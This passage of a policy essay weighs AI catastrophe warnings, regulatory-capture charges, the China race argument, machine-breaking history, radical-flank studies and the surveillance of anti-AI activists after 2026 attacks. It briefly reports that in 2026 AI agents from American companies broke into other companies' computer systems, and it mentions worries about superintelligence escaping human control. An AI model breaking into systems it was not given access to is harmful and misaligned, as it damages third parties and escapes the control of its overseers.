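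Burnham wants to pursue the agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. No country has signed it yet, and the US position in February suggests that Washington will resist. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. His call could therefore delay regulation in Britain.

### California's vetoed bill

Critics often cite California's SB 1047 as a bill misdirected by warnings of catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the bill, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them and made the developers liable for certain disasters. Bareis and colleagues call its framing alarmist, quoting a description of the models it targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They cite critics who say such bills steer American policy away from harms AI is already causing.

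Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024. His veto message agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed it. The same rules would have met the same objections if supporters had argued for them more calmly, so it is hard to blame the veto on apocalyptic language.

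The bill did not stop California from dealing with present harms either. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including some on deepfakes. When he vetoed SB 1047, he asked experts to advise on new rules. Their report informed SB 53, which was written by Scott Wiener, the state senator who also wrote SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A campaign about catastrophic risk therefore contributed to a law, but a much weaker one than the campaigners wanted.

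### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its regulators, often to keep competitors out. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". He made the same accusation about Amodei's November 2026 plan.

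The basic argument is about fixed costs. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $5 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25%, so the big company might welcome the law even if the audit made nobody safer.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* reports that the FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside assessment only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. The newsletter still warns that if the government licensed too few assessors, companies would run out of money waiting for approval.

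Townhall also complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. Mynavi News reports that his November plan keeps existing liability, even for companies that obey the safety rules, and lets states set stricter rules in many areas. A company that wanted only protection from lawsuits and state legislatures would be unlikely to propose those terms. Townhall's complaint about evaluators is harder to dismiss. Some of Anthropic's investors fund groups that campaign for AI safety, and Townhall expects experts from such groups to advise the regulator.

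The charge is strongest when companies warn about their rivals' products. OpenAI and Anthropic have told policymakers that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, are dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. But downloaded models are harder to withdraw if they prove dangerous.

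In September 2026 Sacks tried another argument. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down, since they led the field and needed nobody's permission. He was partly right, as Anthropic's later delay in training showed. But he also told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, while accusing them of wanting to form a cartel. Antitrust law might forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei responds that only a law would be enough, because a single defector can endanger the public even if most companies behave safely.

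### Does it matter who benefits?

Defenders of the warnings reply that a true warning remains true even if someone profits from it. SmarterX, an AI consultancy, quotes a complaint about people who "just keep screaming regulatory capture" as though it explained everything. The defenders' logic is sound, but a company's interest does affect how strongly its claims should count as evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The model's maker would warn her 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings help its business. A warning from the maker should therefore raise her estimate to only 27%. If someone with nothing to gain would warn her 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not, a warning from that person should raise her estimate to 69%. A maker's self-interest can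 make its warning almost useless as evidence of danger, but the warning still isn't evidence that the model is safe.

People therefore need evidence that does not depend on the company's word, such as outside tests and incident reports. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks himself said in May 2025 that it was legitimate to worry about superintelligence escaping human control, but that there was no evidence for the level of alarm. More than a year later, AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

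Even a true warning does not justify every rule proposed in response. Malone News uses the American meat inspection law of 1906 as a warning about AI regulation. The biggest packers supported federal inspection, which helped them export meat, and persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for it. But the fact that packers benefited did not mean the meat was clean, and people could have objected to the subsidy while still wanting inspectors.

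### "China will build it anyway"

Opponents of American AI rules often argue that China will build superintelligence regardless. In August 2026 Sacks said that China would win if the United States tested and approved models before release, Freedom Bunker reports. Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy analyst, told Reason in July 2025 that if someone abroad built an AI that could kill everyone, "no [American] law will matter".

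He is right that an American law cannot directly stop a foreign laboratory, but it could prevent an American company from causing the disaster first. The agents that attacked other computer systems in 2026 came from American companies.

The argument is stronger when it is about delay. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones. If Amodei's waiting period delayed each new generation of models by the full 90 days, the lead would be gone after two generations, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working without the new model's help. Amodei wants to protect the lead by blocking chip exports to China, Chinese access to foreign data centres, and theft of American models. He also uses the fear of authoritarian states to argue against a pause, so opponents of regulation aren't the only people who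 make the China argument. Governments that are sure their rival will race may cause the race themselves, as the race game described earlier illustrates.

In the United States, the China argument also supports federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. Supporters of pre-emption mainly say that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules, and the fear of losing to China makes this seem urgent. But a strict national law would replace those 50 sets of rules just as well as a weak one. In June 2025, while Congress was considering the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the Senate later rejected, Amodei asked for national transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

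The White House tried again with a framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator. The entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, listed the framework as not enacted when the text was collected in July 2026. Ya Libnan reported no new laws between Amodei's September essay and the start of December. The FRONTIER Act, which would also override some state laws, has not passed either.

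Trump said on the day of the September accord that the United States should not "stifle" AI with restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. His administration believes it is in a race with China, yet on June 12, 2026, it took the most drastic action it has taken against AI models, when the Commerce Department cited national security and barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. The company says the government gave it about 90 minutes' notice and no details, so it is unclear whether any public warning influenced the order.

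### Do stories about AI lock in policy?

Some scholars think stories about AI influence policy by limiting the options officials consider. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a MIRI text about extinction, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies harms AI causes to marginalised people. They conclude that each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, whether that is a global halt, free markets or community control.

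Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's text "explicitly fatalistic", which is too strong, since MIRI wants governments to build an off switch for AI development. But they are right that a choice between a worldwide halt and extinction leaves little room for modest measures, such as checking how a system performs after its release.

Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in government policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, set extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which they read as a belief that more computing power means more danger. Officials might also have chosen that threshold because computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. They found a resemblance between texts and policies,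 which is not enough to show that one caused the other.

Bareis and colleagues go further, writing that catastrophe narratives are already creating "political lock-in effects", in which early decisions make later alternatives hard to choose. They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none considered practical conditions such as chips, money and politics. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but a review of academic arguments cannot measure what governments did. Bareis and colleagues' evidence of lock-in comes from a few examples in their introduction, including von der Leyen's speech, SB 1047 and Elon Musk's alliance with Trump.

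Several of these examples suggest the opposite. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, despite his alliance with Musk. Bareis and colleagues also say that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen rejects warnings of extinction and campaigns against the rules they inspire. Britain's AI Security Institute is a better candidate for lock-in because it has outlasted the government that created it, though Oldenburg and Papyshev say it also studies misuse and bias.

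Belief in AI's inevitability may be harder to undo than a presidential order, which a new president can cancel in a day. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a 2022 study by Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this belief reinforces itself, because governments and companies that have invested heavily then need a return. Money already spent on a data centre is also hard to recover.

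### Documented and asserted effects

The best-documented effects of the warnings are on what officials say and discuss. Von der Leyen, for example, quoted one. The campaign for SB 1047 also led to a weaker law that is now in force. The warnings probably helped bring about the Bletchley summit and the White House accord, but other causes could explain much of both. There is no good evidence yet that the 2025 call for a ban, the employees' letter or Amodei's plan has changed any law.

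Most of the alleged harms have less support. The White House commitments of 2023 are the best evidence that talk of future machines weakened rules for existing ones. But experiments did not find that such talk distracted ordinary readers from existing machines, and California regulated both. The United States has no federal licensing system for frontier AI, so the claim that AI companies will capture one is a prediction. Officials clearly use the China argument, but it is not clear that it has decided any vote in Congress.

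Drafts and emails could settle some of these questions. If Sunak's staff were already planning an international summit before May 30, 2023, the extinction statement deserves little credit for it.

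## What sabotage and violence do to a cause

Sabotage and violence rarely stop a technology outright, but they can win smaller concessions, provoke harsher laws, or change what the public thinks of peaceful campaigners on the same side. English workers broke machines on a large scale twice in twenty years, with very different results.

### The Luddites and Captain Swing

The Luddites were textile workers who began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. The first were knitters who made stockings on hand-powered frames. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods, hired untrained workers and cut pay, but not to the frame itself, which was more than two centuries old. In the first year they broke about a thousand frames, mostly belonging to such employers. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". It worked for a while, because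 many employers raised pay.

The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The knitters' committee had lobbied lawfully for a bill against the practices the knitters complained of, but the House of Lords rejected it that summer.

In Yorkshire, skilled men who finished woollen cloth by hand did oppose the machines themselves. They attacked mills, and in April 1812 some of them shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. The machines still spread, according to figures quoted in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Between 1806 and 1817, the number of Yorkshire mills with machines for raising the nap of cloth rose from 5 to 72, and the number of mechanical shears rose from about 100 to more than 1,400.

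The Swing Riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across southern and eastern England. Farm labourers had always spent the winter beating grain from the stalk by hand, and threshing machines took that work away. Rioters sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing" and burned haystacks. They also destroyed 387 threshing machines, by the count in Hobsbawm and George Rudé's *Captain Swing* (1969).

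In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to locate threshing machines and found that the Swing riots were more likely in parishes that had them. Differences in soil, which affected where the machines were worth buying, helped them show that the machines were a cause of the unrest. Their main result is about why people rioted. The case that the riots also delayed the machines rests largely on Hobsbawm and Rudé, who concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale and that Swing was the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century.

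Courts tried nearly 2,000 people for the riots that won this delay, hanged 19 and transported about 480 to Australia. The riots also had a political effect that few rioters can have planned. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Those results helped to bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which did not give farm labourers the vote.

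The Swing riots probably succeeded where the Yorkshire Luddites failed because farmers had little to lose by giving in. Labour was cheap in winter, and farmers paid local taxes to support the men whom threshing machines put out of work. Some Norfolk magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the government told magistrates to protect machinery like any other property. A Yorkshire mill owner who gave up his machines would have lost business to competitors who kept theirs.

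AI companies are in the mill owner's position. Their opponents also need far more than the labourers did. A labourer in Kent got his winter's work back if the farmers nearby gave way, even if farmers in Scotland kept using machines. Someone who fears extinction gains almost nothing if one company gives way and another builds superintelligence a year later.

### Animal-rights sabotage and the law against it

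American animal-rights activists burned laboratories and released animals in the 1980s, and Congress responded in 1992 with a law against disrupting businesses that use animals. The most effective campaign came later, when Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals, by pressuring anyone who dealt with it. Some activists protested lawfully outside banks and insurers, while others vandalised employees' homes. Several firms stopped doing business with Huntingdon, and in 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the company's listing.

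In March 2006 a jury convicted six SHAC campaigners under the 1992 law, largely for running a website where they published targets' addresses and celebrated attacks on them. In November Congress passed a stronger law, the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. It covers threats and damage aimed at an animal business or at people and companies connected to it, which closely matches SHAC's method. In this case sabotage almost certainly helped bring about the legislation.

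The Act exempts peaceful picketing and other lawful expression, but five activists sued, saying they had given up lawful protests because they feared prosecution. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2014, finding that the law did not cover what they wanted to do. Four Californians who had demonstrated outside researchers' homes spent over a year under indictment before a judge dismissed the charges in 2010 because prosecutors had not specified which of the protesters' acts were crimes.

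Intimidation worked on some scientists. Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up experiments on monkeys in 2006 after activists harassed him and his family at home. But other scientists continued such research, and Huntingdon stayed in business. The movement made one of its larger gains through ordinary politics in 2022, when Congress ended the requirement that companies test new drugs on animals before human trials. Nobody can say whether sabotage delayed that law or helped it pass by keeping the subject in the news.

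### Radicals and moderates in experiments

Historians cannot observe what would have happened in 1811 without the Luddites, so psychologists and sociologists have used experiments to study the radical flank effect, the change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its radicals. The results look contradictory at first.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about protesters who used either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The movements included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its central cause less. They thought the extreme tactics were immoral and so identified less with the protesters, largely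 regardless of their own politics.

Two years later Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg published *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, which reported two experiments with 2,772 participants. This time people read about a movement with two factions. The description of the moderate faction never changed, but the other faction was sometimes radical. People supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. A faction with radical aims but ordinary tactics did not produce this effect.

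Two other studies used real events. In 2016 a riot broke out in Barcelona during a survey that asked about 15-M, a broad Spanish protest movement. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) compared the people interviewed before the riot with those interviewed after it. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022.

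| Study | Tactic | Whose support they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues (2020) | Highway blockades, vandalism | The movement that used the tactic, and its cause | Fell |
| Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) | A street riot | The wider movement | Fell by 12 percentage points |
| Simpson and colleagues (2022) | Property destruction, violence | A separate moderate faction | Rose |
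| Ostarek and colleagues (2024) | A non-violent motorway blockade | Friends of the Earth, a moderate group | Rose from 50.3% to 52.9% |

Most of the disagreement arises because the studies measured support for different groups. People turned against groups that used extreme tactics and toward a separate group that didn't. The Barcelona riot hurt 15-M because it was a loose movement with no clear boundary separating it from the rioters. Support fell among people outside the movement's core supporters.

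The British result is the weakest of the four as evidence of causation. Everyone in the survey lived through the same protests, so there was no comparison group, and a UN climate conference opened in Egypt that week. Ostarek and colleagues found that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, which fits a radical flank effect. But people who paid more attention to climate news would probably have noticed both groups.

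Support for a moderate group also doesn't necessarily turn into votes or laws. Omar Wasow (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s. Counties near non-violent protests moved toward the Democrats by 1.6% to 2.5% in presidential elections. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. The violence probably moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, enough to decide that year's election. Yet Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools. Together, the studies suggest that voters' response depends on whether they see a riot mainly as a crime or as a sign of neglect.

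### Would AI protest work the same way?

No published experiment seems to have tested how protest or violence against AI affects support for AI's peaceful critics. The existing studies are a rough guide at best, because hardly any examined an attempt to kill a named person. Destroying property and blocking traffic are much milder than throwing a firebomb at someone's house.

The favourable effect also depends on the public being able to tell the factions apart. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack raises support for a peaceful group by 3 points among people who know it is separate from the attacker, and lowers it by 5 points among people who don't. If 30% of the public know the difference, support falls by 2.6 points overall. The group gains support only if more than five people in eight know the difference. Probably few Americans could describe how PauseAI differs from Stop AI,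 whereas Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades. Calling every pessimist a "doomer" makes the distinction harder to see.

Peaceful critics of AI also need a radical flank less than most movements do. Radicals help by making moderate demands seem reasonable, but most Americans already tell pollsters they want more regulation of AI. Campaigners mainly need politicians to act on that opinion, and violence gives hesitant politicians an excuse not to.

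Stop AI is a more useful case than the April attackers because its members block doors but reject violence. Simpson and colleagues' results suggest that its demand for a permanent ban will not by itself make PauseAI look moderate. Its blockades might make PauseAI look moderate, as Just Stop Oil's seem to have done for Friends of the Earth, but they would probably make Stop AI itself less popular.

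### Who got the blame for the April attacks

PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, but journalists still questioned the peaceful groups about it. *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune newsletter sent six days after the attack, linked to an article on PauseAI and Stop AI under a headline about the questions they faced. It also reported that OpenAI had released a new cybersecurity model, so the attack had evidently not halted the company.

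Altman responded in a blog post on the day of the attack, writing that he sympathised with people who distrust technology and that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Neither statement was aimed only at AI's critics, and Altman himself had warned of disaster for years.

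Sriram Krishnan, an investor who advised the White House on AI, was less even-handed. Two days after the attack he wrote that "doomers" should look hard at what they had "helped incite". People on X replied that AI executives had been making similar predictions. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, told The Washington Post that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about very high stakes as a justification for extreme acts, and said that preventing this had to be a continuing effort. His answer is better, because campaigners can take responsibility for explaining why violence is wrong without accepting that their warning caused a crime.

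Altman's appeal to the democratic process drew a different objection. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* listed OpenAI's efforts against regulation, including lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act and support for an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. OpenAI had also sent a sheriff with a subpoena to the home of an advocate for California's SB 53, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was influencing nonprofits. A company that asks its critics to trust lawful channels has a harder time convincing them if it is also trying to defeat the laws they propose, even though it is entitled to lobby and issue subpoenas.

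The US attorney's promise to treat the firebombing as domestic terrorism mostly affects the investigation and the sentence, because American law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a separate crime. If Daniel Moreno-Gama is convicted of federal arson and the judge finds that he meant to coerce the government or intimidate a civilian population, the sentencing guidelines would recommend more than 17 years in prison, before any reduction for a guilty plea. His lawyers could argue that a handful of AI executives are not a "population".

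Nobody seems to have polled the same people about AI just before and just after the attacks. Later surveys rule out a lasting collapse in support for the cause. In the AP-NORC poll that September, most adults still said AI was developing too fast. But a modest loss of support in April would be impossible to detect, because so much else had happened by September, including Jacob Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown.

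### Monitoring of activists

Police had started watching critics of AI before anyone attacked Altman's home. Gizmodo's *Philly cops are reportedly monitoring anti-AI memes according to internal alert* describes a confidential bulletin, based on a report from the previous December, that noted people in the Philadelphia area who spoke out against AI. It also says the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centres have used the label "anti-tech extremists" in their reports. The label could be harmless if officers kept it for people who plan violence, but memes are weak evidence of such plans.

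Companies watch their critics too. In September 2026 Boguslaw, an investigative reporter writing for The American Prospect, reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists and predict incidents before they happened. He had several pieces of evidence:

- A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, paid $180,000 to $230,000, listed "activism" among the threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime.
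- Anthropic's security staff said on a podcast that Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about breaking events, had given them an hour's warning that a protest had been moved forward. They took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance.
- A security manager said on the same podcast that the goal was to move from reacting to "predictive and preventative" work.
- Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracked "persons of interest" over time to catch signs of escalation early, and it routinely reported threats to the police.

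Anthropic rejected the article's headline and framing. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*, the company said it was not building a predictive system to surveil activists and had never said it was. It described the work as ordinary physical security, the kind any large employer has. It did not dispute the advertisement's wording, but said activism was only one of many kinds of risk a security team tracks to protect employees.

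The evidence supports part of each account. The manager did describe prediction as a goal, so the denial is too broad if it means that Anthropic does not try to anticipate threats. But "pre-crime", the most alarming term in the story, is Boguslaw's and appears in none of the remarks he quotes. Avoiding a demonstration is also different from keeping files on the demonstrators. No published evidence shows that Anthropic reported anyone to the police for peaceful protest. The published evidence also doesn't show what the company records about peaceful groups, and outsiders can't check.

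The best-documented police report concerned a customer who told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police but would not give them the messages, so officers could not judge for themselves how serious he was. He later said he had been joking, and he was never charged, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*.

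Anthropic acted differently in November 2026, when a man in South Korea told Claude he would blow up the company's headquarters. The company sent his messages to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Officers searched his apartment on December 2, with a tactical unit on standby, and found no explosives, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*. He too said he had been joking, because Claude's answers frustrated him.

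AI companies have a strong incentive to report too many people to the police. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'* notes that British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a mass shooting because the company's safety team flagged the killer's conversations about guns but decided that they did not meet its threshold for telling the police. According to Common Dreams, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, expects the pressure to report to grow as AI companies become more hated, even though the companies know that some of the people they report should not be targets.

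Suppose a company expects to lose $100 million if it ignores a real threat, and $100,000 in bad publicity if it reports a harmless person. It would save money by reporting anyone with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Among the people just above that line, 999 out of 1,000 would be harmless, and the company's calculation leaves out the harm the search does to them.

### The dispute over security

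The events of April 2026 make it easy to argue for acting early. Five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby, showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it and said the executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and the encounter ended without violence, according to The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*. A guard who hears that cannot know whether the man is a witness, an attacker or someone who is ill.

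Local officials are easier to reach than executives, since few have guards and many of their addresses are public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in the year to April 2026 in which people threatened or harassed local officials over AI policy or data centres. If executives are better protected, attackers could turn to local officials and ordinary researchers instead.

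Supporters of early action can also point to missed signs. Lubrano notes that Moreno-Gama reportedly spoke about "Luigi'ing" executives on a podcast months before the attack, and that some people online reacted to the firebombing by wishing for one every night. But many people make violent jokes about executives, and an investigator who heard the podcast at the time would have had trouble telling his remark from a joke.

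Lubrano wants governments to act, warning that inaction lets extremist ideas spread unchecked. But Lubrano also warns that overreacting can make things worse by seeming to confirm extremists' belief that the state uses technology to watch and control everyone.

The history of nuclear power gives this warning some support. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared anti-nuclear movements in several countries and found that governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation. France did the opposite at Creys-Malville, the site of the Superphénix reactor, where police killed one protester and injured about a hundred in 1977. In January 1982 attackers fired rockets at the unfinished plant, but they did little damage and the reactor opened a few years later. In 1997 a new French government that included the Greens decided to close it. Rucht's comparison can't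 establish that early talks and concessions prevented escalation, because governments may find it easier to talk to movements that were milder to begin with.

Lubrano also criticises the US counter-terrorism strategy of 2026, which makes far-left terrorism a top priority and calls Europe an incubator of terrorism. Left-wing and anarchist groups accounted for 46% of attacks in Europe in 2023 and 26% in 2024, but they mostly damage property and seldom hurt anyone. An agency that looked for anti-technology violence only on the left would miss eco-fascists. It would also miss people with no clear ideology or group, and Moreno-Gama appears to have been one of them.

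Much of what both sides want can be done without monitoring critics. Lubrano recommends building redundancy into critical infrastructure, so that a single failure cannot cause a wider breakdown, and better protecting people who represent the technology industry, such as executives and researchers. A locked lobby door stops a man with a can of kerosene whatever his beliefs, and it does not restrict peaceful protesters outside. The two sides disagree mainly about intelligence-gathering, where a company or police force has to decide whose words to record. A rule that officers need evidence of a threat before they open a file on someone would have allowed files on the man with the envelope, the customer with the rifle and the member whom Stop AI reported in 2025, but not on residents who speak against a data centre at a zoning meeting. The rule would miss an attacker who told nobody his plans,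 but keeping a file on every critic of AI would very probably miss him too.
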